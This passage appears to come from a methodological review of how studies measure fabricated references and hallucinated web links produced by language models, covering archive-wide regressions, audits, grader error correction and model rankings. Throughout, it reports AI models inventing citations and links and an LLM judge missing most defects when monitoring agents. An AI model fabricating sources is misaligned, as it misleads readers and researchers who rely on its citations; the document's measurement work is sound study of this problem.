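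The calculation is a regression, which estimates several influences on an outcome at once:

*U* = *α* + *ε*<sub>month</sub> + *γ*<sub>venue</sub> + random error.

*U* is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 otherwise. *γ* accounts for the usual rate of unmatched references for each cited journal or conference, so the result doesn't change just because authors start citing a poorly indexed journal more often. *ε* is how far the unmatched rate in a given month exceeds the rate in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues multiply *ε* by that month's number of references to get the number of hallucinated ones. For the last months of 2025, they extend an exponential curve fitted to the earlier counts. Their total for 2025 across arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central is 146,932 hallucinated references.

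The subtraction removes false positives without anyone having to know how common they are. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both months, then

rise in reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × rise in base rate.

Missed fabrications don't cancel out this way. If specificity is close to 100% and sensitivity is 80%, a measured rise of 0.27 percentage points means a true rise of about 0.34. The method also subtracts any fabrications that were already common before ChatGPT, and it can't separate a chatbot's fabrications from those of paper mills (companies that sell fraudulent manuscripts) if both increased.

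### Does ordinary error stay constant?

The unmatched rate was fairly stable in all four archives from 2020 until the release of ChatGPT and rose steeply from mid-2024. Any other explanation has to fit that timing and apply to archives that supply references in different ways. arXiv supplies them through authors' source files and PDFs, SSRN through Crossref, and the other two through tagged text.

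Indexing delay could still contribute to the rise in the unmatched rate. Zhao and colleagues date their copies of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex to September and November 2025. A new article cited in 2022 had three years to enter those copies, while one cited in August 2025 may have had only weeks. The unmatched rate would rise toward the end of the series even if nobody used a language model. Delay is a poor explanation for a rise that began more than a year before the copies were made, and the final search in Google Scholar probably caught many new articles. But delay could make the rise look steeper in the last months, which influence the curve used to project the rest of 2025.

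Zhao and colleagues report no separate test of this. They could test it by looking up the references from 2022 in a copy of the index from 2022, so that old and new references had the same amount of time to be indexed. Dropping recent works would be less informative, since invented references often have recent dates too.

An index's coverage can also get worse over time. OpenAlex covers Chinese articles from 2022 less well than those from 2010, and a fixed allowance for each journal can't correct for a decline in that journal's coverage. Excluding rarely cited venues removes many non-English journals, which reduces this problem for PubMed Central but not for the other three archives.

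Authors may also be citing more software, datasets and web pages, which the indexes often lack. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove such entries, which made up about 2.6% of all references. Suppose it wrongly kept one in 50 of them and Google Scholar found none of those. They would add 0.05 percentage points to the unmatched rate, and if authors then cited twice as many such sources, the estimated hallucination rate would rise by another 0.05 points. That is a modest part of the 0.27 points reported for PubMed Central, but the one-in-50 error rate is made up, because Zhao and colleagues give no accuracy figure for this step.

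Changes in parsing are harder to rule out from the published checks. The team compared extraction methods on arXiv papers, and the sets of references they produced overlapped by 85% to 94%. The methods mostly agree, but the number of mistakes they made could still have differed between 2021 and 2025. However, a change in one archive's files would not raise the rate in all four archives.

The team also checked the effect of some changes in the archives' contents. PubMed Central began to include preprints during the period, so they excluded papers from four preprint servers. SSRN took in many more papers from outside the social sciences, but the rise remained when they looked only at social science. The rise also remained when they changed the cut-offs, by accepting less similar titles as matches or requiring fewer citations in Google Scholar, but this does not show that ordinary error stayed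 constant.

In the most direct test, eight students searched the internet, without language-model tools, for 100 unmatched references from each of the four archives, all from the third quarter of 2025. If ordinary error has stayed constant, the share of these references that are invented should equal the excess divided by the total unmatched rate. With the illustrative figures above, that is 270 of 370, or 73%. In all four archives, the predicted share fell within the 95% confidence interval from the students' check.

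A sample of 100 could detect a large change in ordinary error but not a small one. If ordinary error had grown by half, from 100 to 150 per 100,000, only 59% of the unmatched references would be invented, and a sample showing 59% has an interval of about 49% to 68%, which excludes 73%. If it had grown by a fifth, the share would be 68%, too close to 73% for the sample to distinguish. The students also relied on failed searches, so a real work that isn't online would count as invented and make the prediction look better than it is. The hand check is good evidence that most of the rise is real, but the figure of 146,932 is only a rough estimate.

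### Two very different rates for PubMed Central

Both teams studied the open-access part of PubMed Central, so their results should be comparable there.

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,471,758 | 374,807 (a random 10% sample) |
| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | 2020 to 2025 |
| References | 97.1 million, all with a PubMed number | 19.2 million before exclusions |
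| What counts | No match in four indexes, after filters | Rise in the unmatched rate since November 2022 |
| Result | 0.004% over the whole period | 0.27% in August 2025 |
| Check on errors | Precision of 91%; sensitivity unknown | Hand check of 100 unmatched references |

The second rate is about 65 times the first. Part of the gap arises because the 0.004% average includes years when fabrication was rare. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Each paper had about 39 references with PubMed numbers, so the rate per reference was 0.013%. That is three times the average for the whole period, but the second rate is still about 20 times as high.

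Scope could explain most of the rest, because Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, and an invented reference will seldom have one. Publishing software often adds the number after the author submits the paper. Inera's *PubMed Reference Checking & Correction*, the manual for one such product, says the software adds a link to PubMed only if it finds a matching record. Sequeira (2005), in *References for Articles Archived in PubMed Central® can be Displayed in PubMed®*, describes a similar limit in PubMed itself, which listed a paper's references only where it could match them. A reference to an article that doesn't exist will usually match nothing and so get no number.

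Some invented references evidently do get a number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggests that faulty matching by publishers or PubMed Central gave them the numbers of similar real works. If so, the audit mostly counted inventions that resembled a real article closely enough for the software to match them. The same reader found nine apparently invented references, none with a working DOI, in a paywalled materials-science article that the audit could not have included.

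If 0.013% of the references with a PubMed number are fabricated and the overall rate is 0.27%, then about 1.1% of the excluded references, which have no number, must be fabricated. That is plausible, and a person could test it by checking 1,000 of them, which should include about 11 fabrications.

Definitions matter less here, because both teams looked mainly at whether the title exists. But Topaz and colleagues filtered out doubtful cases before giving a verdict, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted the whole rise, including any part caused by indexing delay. The teams may also have treated Google Scholar's citation-only entries differently. Zhao and colleagues required such entries to have at least three citations. If Topaz and colleagues accepted all of them, they missed some fabrications.

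### The *Nature* analysis

In a third design, reported in *Nature* in April 2026, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, whose Veracity tool checks citations against scholarly databases and the web. The company randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers per month from each of five large publishers.

Veracity looked for the closest match to each reference and flagged serious problems, such as a mismatched title or an article missing from a journal that databases index well. The company then gave each publication a risk score based on how many serious problems it had and how typical they were of AI. To learn which problems were typical, the company had two AI models write 20,000 papers.

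*Nature*'s journalists checked the 100 publications with the highest scores. For each suspicious citation, they tried the link or DOI, searched the web, and then looked in the cited journal's archives. In 65 publications, they could not find the work cited in at least one reference. In 22, the flagged references were genuine, and the tool had flagged some of them because it misread a journal's reference style. The other 13 remained unclear, for example because the cited article was supposedly in a regional journal in another language.

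If 65 in 4,000 publications is typical, about 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference. This estimate may be too low, because the tool found some risk in a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand. It is also uncertain because the sample came entirely from five large publishers. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the data company Digital Science expects smaller publishers to do worse, since they have fewer resources for checking.

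The *Nature* result falls between the other two. It implies that at least one publication in 62 contains a fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 for 2025 in the audit by Topaz and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues' papers have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly one fabricated reference for every seven papers. If affected papers have 1.4 each, as Topaz and colleagues found, about one paper in ten is affected, or somewhat fewer because the 0.27% excludes references without titles. For *Nature*'s sample to reach one in ten, nearly all of its few hundred unchecked publications would have to contain a fabricated reference. Either Veracity misses a great many fabrications, or 0.27% is too high for journals from large publishers. The samples differ too much in subject and month to tell which.

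### Correcting a total for known errors

If researchers know how often their grader errs, they can correct the total without revisiting any case. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by taking the relation between the reported rate and the base rate and solving it for the base rate:

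true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the flags expected if every cited work were real. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the remainder to allow for missed fabrications. Suppose a grader flags 6% of references and has a sensitivity of 90%.

| Specificity | Calculation | Corrected rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
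| 98% | 0.04 / 0.88 | 4.5% | 68% |
| 96% | 0.02 / 0.86 | 2.3% | 35% |
| 94% | 0 / 0.84 | 0% | 0% |

A difference of four percentage points in specificity can separate a serious problem from no problem. Sensitivity matters much less. At 98% specificity, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the corrected rate only from 4.5% to 5.1%.

If specificity is 93%, the formula gives −1.2%, an impossible rate. The grader flagged fewer references than false positives alone would produce at that specificity, so the specificity estimate is too low or doesn't apply to these references. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. A corrected rate of zero doesn't show that nothing is fabricated, because the true rate may be too low for that grader to measure.

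The formula also becomes unreliable when the grader performs close to chance. *HalRef*, one of the five checkers that Badalova and Mayr tested, caught 73% of problematic references but also flagged 75% of sound ones. This makes the denominator about −0.02, and dividing by such a small number turns small errors in the numerator into large ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies the same problem for any weak judge (a language model that grades other models' output).

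Correcting for a judge's errors doesn't help when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitors AI agents handling transactions. In one batch it raised no flags, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With an observed rate of zero, the formula gives zero or less for any specificity. In other batches, the judge flagged some conversations but caught only about a fifth of defects, so correction raised the rate three- to sixfold. The researchers call this an order of magnitude, not a measurement, because they had not measured specificity and their sensitivity figure was for types of defect rather than single turns of a conversation.

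### Planting works whose status is known

Researchers can estimate a grader's specificity by mixing references to real works into the set and counting how many the grader flags as fabricated. They can estimate sensitivity the same way, using references they know to be invented. Graders shouldn't know which items are planted, or they may search harder for them.

The real works should be about as obscure as the ones in the audit, because almost any grader can find famous articles. Researchers could draw reports, theses and articles from complete registers, in the same proportions as in the reference lists under study. They should also cite these works the way authors do, with abbreviated journal names, translated titles and the occasional wrong year.

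Researchers can use fake references that earlier audits confirmed as invented, or ask language models for new ones and check by hand that they don't exist. Some should be chimeric, since those are harder to catch. Fakes from a published list have a drawback, because a search may now find the list itself or later papers that mention them.

Test items that are too tidy give badly wrong corrections. In *CiteAudit*'s tidy test set, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real references and caught about 91% of the fakes, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But it flagged about 48% of the real references from actual manuscripts. An auditor who corrected that second result using the test-set figures would assume a specificity of 100% and estimate a fabrication rate of 0.48 / 0.91, or 53%, although none of those references is fabricated.

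The number of planted items also matters. If the grader flags 2 of 100 real works, its specificity is 98%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 99.4%. With an observed fabrication rate of 6% and a sensitivity of 90%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 6.1%. If the grader flags 20 of 1,000 real works, that range narrows to between 3.4% and 5.3%. For a set like İlter's survey papers, where about 0.14% of references are fabricated, even 1,000 is far too few, because a grader that flagged none of 3,000 real works could still have a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

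At a corrected rate of 2.3%, a one-percentage-point error in specificity changes the result about 42 times as much as the same error in sensitivity, so most of the planted items should be real. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide a limited number of test items between real and fabricated ones to make the confidence interval as short as possible.

That interval has to include the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity as well as in the audited sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* gives an example in which a language model judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. In a test, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random selection of the 82 reviewed papers and new values for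 both accuracy figures, with a spread that reflected the small size of the tests. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. The researchers acknowledge that this method assumes the model was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* shows what happens when a test set has too few items of one kind. Only three of its hand-labelled film recommendations were missing from the catalogue, so one of the two accuracy figures was based on just those three. Three of the four corrected rates for films were negative. The labelling form also showed labellers the judge's verdict, which may have made the judge look more accurate than it was.

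Instead of planting items, researchers can also check a random sample of the audited references by hand. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method for this called PPI++. It starts with the fabrication rate found by hand, then adds the judge's rate for the full set minus its rate for the sample. Suppose people find that 4% of the sample is fabricated, while the judge flags 7% of the sample and 6% of the full set. The sample seems to contain slightly more suspicious references than the full set, so the estimate drops from 4% to 3%. In practice, the method applies only the fraction of this adjustment that makes the estimate least variable.

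A random sample contains the kinds of references being audited, but it contains very few fabrications when they are rare (about three in 2,000 references at İlter's rate). If researchers can't use planted items or a large sample, they may still be able to bound the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a method that uses such bounds.

### Reporting a range for unresolved items

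When some references remain unresolved, researchers can report two rates, one that counts none of them as fabricated and one that counts them all. In *Nature*'s sample, 65 of about 4,000 publications had an invalid reference and 13 more were unclear, so the range is 1.6% to 2.0%. The hand check covered only 100 publications, so this range accounts for the unclear cases but not for any invalid references the screening missed.

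Graders have to record why a reference has no match if they want to report a range. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a study of five language models' advice on orthodontics, separates citations that no lookup could find from those whose lookup failed. It reports hallucination rates under two definitions, and the more permissive one counts every citation the study couldn't verify.

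It also tested its DOI check on five DOIs known to exist, and the check found all five. This shows that the software runs, but five tests are too few to measure its error rate. A lookup that missed a third of real DOIs would still pass such a test about 13% of the time.

A range is of little use if too many cases are unresolved. If we treat the references that Topaz and colleagues excluded as unresolved, the fabrication rate among all 125.6 million references could be from 0.003% to almost 23%. The upper figure is implausible, but we can't justify a lower one without checking some of the excluded references.

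Planted items can narrow the range, because graders will leave some of those unresolved too. Suppose a grader calls 6% of the audited references fabricated and leaves 3% unresolved, so the range is 6% to 9%. It calls 4% of the planted real works fabricated and leaves 3% unresolved. It calls 90% of the planted fakes fabricated and leaves 5% unresolved. If only the "fabricated" verdicts are counted, the corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or 2.3%. If the unresolved ones are counted too, it is (0.09 − 0.07) / (0.95 − 0.07), also 2.3%. The two results agree because the grader left about as many audited references unresolved as it would if nearly all of them were real. The corrected rate is well below the range of 6% to 9% because that range was widened for unresolved references but not adjusted for real works that the grader had called fabricated.

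## Can the grading method change which model looks worst?

A grader who makes errors at the same rates on two models will still put them in the right order, so ranking the models seems safer than measuring either one. Suppose one model fabricates 5% of its references and another 15%, and the grader catches 95% of fabricated references but wrongly flags 10% of real ones. The reported rates are about 14% and 23%. The order is right, but the difference has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 8.5 (10 × 0.85, since sensitivity + specificity − 1 is 0.85). The second model's reported rate is only 1.6 times the first's, although its true rate is three times as high.

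A grader can rank two models in the wrong order if it makes more mistakes with one than with the other. Graders are much more likely to wrongly flag a real work if no index lists it, and some models may cite more of these works. Suppose two models each fabricate 5% of their references, but 5% of the first model's real citations are unindexed, compared with 40% of the second's. The grader catches 95% of fabricated references, and wrongly flags 1% of indexed works and 40% of unindexed ones.

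| Per 10,000 references | First model | Second model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fabricated references flagged | 475 | 475 |
| Real, indexed works flagged | 90 | 57 |
| Real, unindexed works flagged | 190 | 1,520 |
| Total flagged | 755 | 2,052 |
| Reported fabrication rate | 7.6% | 20.5% |

The second model looks almost three times as bad as the first, although both fabricate equally often. The first model could fabricate 19% of its references and still score slightly better than the second. Correcting the totals for known errors doesn't help if researchers measure specificity on a mixture of both models' references. In this example, that would give corrected rates of −2.6% and 12.6%, so they need to measure specificity separately for each model.

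### Dead links and hallucinated links

Models that search the web usually cite web addresses, which a grader can test by opening them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used software to test the links from ten systems that had answered 100 research questions in English and Chinese. They counted a link as dead if the request returned an error or failed to connect, unless the website was refusing automated visitors. The software then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. They called a dead link "stale" if the archive had a copy, meaning that a real page had disappeared, and "hallucinated" if it had none.

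| System | Links | Dead | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
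| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Gemini's deep research agent is the worst whether models are ranked by dead links or by hallucinated links, but much of the remaining order changes. OpenAI's deep research agent has a higher rate of dead links than GPT-4o search (10.1% against 8.8%) but a much lower rate of hallucinated links (3.5% against 8.8%). The difference in dead links could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o search runs from 5.9% to 11.6%, but the difference in hallucinated links is too large for that.

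Rao and colleagues also report that deep research agents hallucinate links at a higher rate than ordinary search models, 10.7% against 4.8%. This result comes from one system, Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent did better than the average search model.

The last four OpenAI models in the table had about 109 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues conclude that whenever these models cite a dead link, they have made it up. But a problem with the lookup could produce the same uniform result. For example, if a company's software adds a tracking code to every link, the archive may have the page under the plain address but return no match for the longer one.

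### Reddit and publishers' websites

In a second test, three newer models answered 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 links, 8.2% were dead. The rate was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rao and colleagues took these links from the parts of each system's output that record search results and sources, so a search engine had probably found most of them. That makes a dead link in this test weaker evidence that the model invented something.

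Whether Claude or GPT-5.1 looks worse depends on how Reddit links are counted, because they made up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links and none of Claude's. Reddit limits automated requests, so working links fail when software checks thousands at once. Rao and colleagues opened some by hand, found that they worked, and counted all 15,273 of GPT-5.1's Reddit links as live. They also report the results under two other counting rules.

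| Treatment of Reddit links | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Counted as live | 9.4% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Left out | 9.4% | 4.2% | 10.4% |
| Counted as dead | 9.4% | 4.9% | 26.7% |

The figure of 26.7% is certainly too high, but GPT-5.1 would overtake Claude if just one in 20 of its Reddit links were dead.

Publishers' websites cause a similar problem for Claude. ScienceDirect, ResearchGate and other sites often refuse requests from software, returning a 403 error. This happened with 17.0% of Claude's links and 6.6% of Gemini's, with GPT-5.1 in between. Rao and colleagues did not count these links as dead. If they had, Claude's rate of dead links would have been 26.4%, the highest of the three unless they had also counted the Reddit links as dead.

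The choice of questions can also change the ranking. GPT-5.1 had a higher rate of dead links than Claude in 12 of the 15 fields that the paper lists. Claude did worse overall mainly because 17.4% of its healthcare and medicine links were dead, compared with 7.1% of GPT-5.1's. With fewer medical questions, GPT-5.1 could have come last.

In another experiment, on a fifth of the questions, Rao and colleagues counted a link as dead only if the site returned error 404 ("not found"). Claude went from worst to best, with 4.9% dead links, compared with 6.1% for Gemini and 16.0% for GPT-5.1. A narrower rule can only lower the rate for a given set of links, so GPT-5.1's increase must have another cause, perhaps a different mix of links.

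When the models could call the checker and replace failed links, all three reduced their dead links to below 1%. But 10% to 20% of their final links still returned errors that the checker couldn't interpret. A low dead-link rate after this correction partly reflects which links the checker can judge.

### Are the link rates lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds, and some of the errors do push the rates down. For example, an invented address on a publisher's website counts as live if the site blocks all automated visitors, and so does an invented Reddit thread.

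The researchers opened 600 links with unclear errors in an automated browser. Of these, 32% displayed a page, 57% led to a paywall or other barrier, and 11% were dead. The paper counts the first two groups as "not dead". By that definition, 99.7% of the links that had returned error 403 were not dead, but only 15.9% displayed a page. The rest led to a barrier on a working website, and a site may show the same barrier for an address that never existed. The recheck therefore confirms that the publisher exists, but usually doesn't confirm that the article does.

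Other errors push the rates up. If a real page has disappeared and the archive never saved it, the software labels the link hallucinated. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this, yet list it among their reasons for calling the rates lower bounds. The size of the error depends on what share of vanished pages the archive saved. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 6.6% of links were stale. If the archive saved 80% of vanished pages, another 1.65% of the agent's links pointed to real pages without a copy, and its hallucination rate would be about 1.9%, not 3.5%. If the archive saved only 65%, the rate would be about zero.

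The browser recheck also found that 52% of the links that had failed to connect were not dead. The main test counted failed connections as dead, so it probably labeled some links on working websites "hallucinated".

Coverage varies between kinds of pages. *How to Search the Internet Archive Without Indexing It* (2017) reported that the archive had 94% of first-page search results on popular subjects, but a smaller share of recent or frequently changing pages. Coverage also varies by language and national domain, which *Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language* (2013) measured across several archives. Rao and colleagues didn't systematically compare languages, although their first test included Chinese questions. Suppose the archive has 90% of vanished English pages but only 60% of Chinese ones, and 10% of each model's links lead to real pages that have vanished.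 The grader would then wrongly count 1% of links as hallucinated for a model that cites only English pages, and 4% for one that cites only Chinese pages.

Several websites have since made the problem worse by restricting the archive. SiliconANGLE's *Reddit says its blocking the Internet Archive to stop sneaky AI scrapers* (2025) reports that Reddit barred the archive from saving anything except the homepage. By April 2026, 23 major news sites were blocking the archive's crawler, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). *The Guardian* allows the crawler but keeps its articles out of the archive's API, so an automated lookup may find nothing even if a copy exists. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that local newspapers are blocking the archive too. A model that often cites news or Reddit could therefore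 get a higher hallucination rate next year even if it invents no more links than before.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the lower-bound claim. It applies Rao and colleagues' categories to links from real conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and to links from controlled tests of newer models. Only 1–2% of the cited links counted as hallucinated by this definition, and some of those had come from the search results, so the models hadn't made them up. Rao and colleagues' rates could therefore be too high or too low.

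### How studies of many models treat "not found"

Lowering Naser's cut-off for a match from 80 points to 65 reduces the hallucination rate of all ten models, which cite from memory, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Hallucinated, cut-off 80 | Rank | Hallucinated, cut-off 65 | Rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 1 | 9.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 2 | 17.8% | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 4 | 11.8% | 2 |
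| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 5 | 16.7% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 6 | 23.8% | 10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 9 | 18.0% | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 10 | 22.8% | 9 |

In Naser's table, the worst model is Haiku 4.5 at one cut-off and Kimi K2.5 at the other. GPT-5-nano's fabrication rate is about half GPT-4o-mini's at the stricter cut-off and slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini's at the lenient one. These results contradict the paper's statement that the top three and bottom two models are the same at either cut-off. The lenient results are probably closer to the truth, since nearly all the sampled references that scored 65 to 79 were real.

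In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. The share of responses whose titles matched nothing in the four indexes ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral.

Opus 4.8 has the lowest fabrication rate partly because it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of responses. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom declined. Neither way of counting is obviously fairer. The published reference was fabricated in 50 of the 69 passages, so declining may often have been the best answer.

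Sonnet 4.5 would look similar to Opus 4.6 if graders checked only titles, but much worse if they also checked authors. Sonnet 4.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% of responses, and Opus 4.6 did so in 77.6%. But Sonnet 4.5 got every checked detail right in only 19.9% of responses, compared with 54.6% for Opus 4.6. When a model got the authors wrong, it had typically kept the real first author and invented the others.

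Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, kept uncertain references in a separate category. They asked four models, also without web search, for references on 144 questions, using five kinds of instruction, and collected 17,443 references. Software compared each reference with records in Crossref and Semantic Scholar. It counted close matches as existing, partial matches as unresolved, and references with a weak match or none as fabricated. The results with the basic instruction were as follows.

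| Model | Existing | Unresolved | Fabricated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 46.2% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 48.4% | 28.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 46.8% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 56.3% | 36.9% |

Qwen is the worst model if only the last column counts. If unresolved references also count as fabricated, Llama is slightly worse (93.2% against 91.0%). These models are old, but the same problem would arise with newer ones that had this many unresolved references.

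The researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 existed, and 15 still couldn't be resolved. Applying these shares to every model raises the fabrication rates to about 66% for Qwen and 63% for Llama. But the 35 references were pooled across models, so the researchers can't tell from them whether one model's unresolved references are more often real than another's.

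The unresolved category also doesn't help real works missing from both indexes, because the software labels a reference fabricated if it finds no similar record. Sato's working paper would probably get that label, although "unresolved" would describe it better. Zhao, Tang and Qian acknowledge that preprints, workshop papers and articles from regional venues could be mislabelled this way.

### Famous papers and hard-to-index web pages

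When models cite from memory, they disproportionately cite famous papers. The real papers cited by the models in Naser's study had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that models chose references with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those human authors chose for the same purpose. Rao and colleagues report that in earlier work by Algaba and colleagues, about 90% of the real papers GPT-4o cited were among the 10% most cited in their fields.

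This preference makes the models' real references easier to confirm, because nearly every index has the famous papers. A grader will wrongly flag a smaller share of them than of the references in a typical human-written list. It also suggests that a model citing from memory will seldom have as many as 40% of its real citations outside the indexes, as the second model did in the opening example.

The preference is stronger in some models than in others. Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5, which have the highest rates at Naser's lenient cut-off, also cite the least famous papers, with medians of 359 and 362. Some of their unmatched references may be real works that are hard to find. But models also remember obscure papers less accurately. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* mentions a study by Niimi in which accuracy rose with a paper's citation count. Naser's medians can't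 separate the two explanations, because they include only references that the software confirmed.

Models with web search can cite many pages that no bibliographic index lists. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but never appeared in Claude's. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, was prominent only in DeepSeek's. A grader who searched Crossref or OpenAlex for such pages would find none of them, and would wrongly flag more citations as fabricated for some models than for others.

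It is less clear whether search leads models to obscure websites. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines other than ChatGPT generally returned less popular websites than traditional search engines. The median site from Gemini ranked 3,805th in popularity, compared with 746th for Google. Amani and colleagues found that models then cited the more popular sites among their results. But pages on popular sites can still be hard to confirm. Reddit is one of the most visited websites in the world, but the scholarly indexes don't include its threads, and the Wayback Machine has not captured them since August 2025.

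Neither study measured what share of the cited pages a bibliographic index would contain. Models with search probably cite more material outside the indexes than models that cite from memory, and probably vary more in this respect, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Which gaps are too large for grading error?

If two models fabricate equally often and the grader catches their fabrications equally well, the gap between their reported fabrication rates can't exceed the difference between their false-positive rates. To create a gap of 13 percentage points, the grader would have to wrongly flag at least 13 more of every 100 real citations from one model than from the other.

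By this test, the gap between Ministral 3B (98.4%) and Sonnet 4.5 (13.0%) is real. Grading error could explain it only if four indexes and a hand review missed the titles of at least 85% of Ministral's real references. Nothing suggests that the indexes are that incomplete for biomedical papers.

Xu and colleagues provide an even better test. They asked 13 models for computer-science references, and the share flagged as invalid ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. They then checked 400 flagged references from all the models by hand and found that 392 were invalid, which implies about 3,300 wrong flags in the whole set. Even if all of those wrong flags were on Hunyuan's references, its rate would still be 74%.

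The same check can't determine the order near the top, where GLM-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max all have rates between 21% and 24%. If all 3,300 wrong flags had been on Claude Sonnet 4's output, its true rate would be 10%, the lowest of the 13 models. That is very unlikely, but a much less uneven split of the wrong flags could still change the order of the three.

In Naser's study, GPT-5-mini probably did fabricate references less often than Haiku 4.5. At the lenient cut-off, their rates are 9.3% and 22.8%. For Haiku 4.5 to have fabricated no more often than GPT-5-mini, about 60% of its unmatched references would have to be real, but only 11% were in the sample from all the models. The study doesn't show whether Haiku 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 is worse, because applying the results of Naser's sample check to both models puts each at about 22%.

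In the study by Zhao, Tang and Qian, Claude Sonnet should also keep a lower fabrication rate than Llama. For their rates to be equal, the share of unresolved references that are fabricated would have to differ greatly between the two models, for example 100% for Claude and 44% for Llama. Qwen and Llama are too close to rank. If 46% of Qwen's unresolved references were fabricated, as in the hand check, and 51% of Llama's were, their rates would be equal. Checking 200 unresolved references from each model would still leave each model's fabrication rate uncertain by three to four percentage points, about as much as the gap between the two.

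GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also too close to rank on links. The difference between OpenAI's deep research agent and GPT-4o search is larger and harder to attribute to the grading method. Missing archive copies would make the agent's true hallucination rate lower than the reported 3.5%, which would widen the gap, because GPT-4o search had no stale links and its 8.8% would stay the same. Only a fault specific to GPT-4o search's links, such as a tracking code that made every archive lookup fail, could explain the gap. Someone could settle this in an afternoon by opening its 34 or so dead links by hand and looking for each in the archive without any added code.
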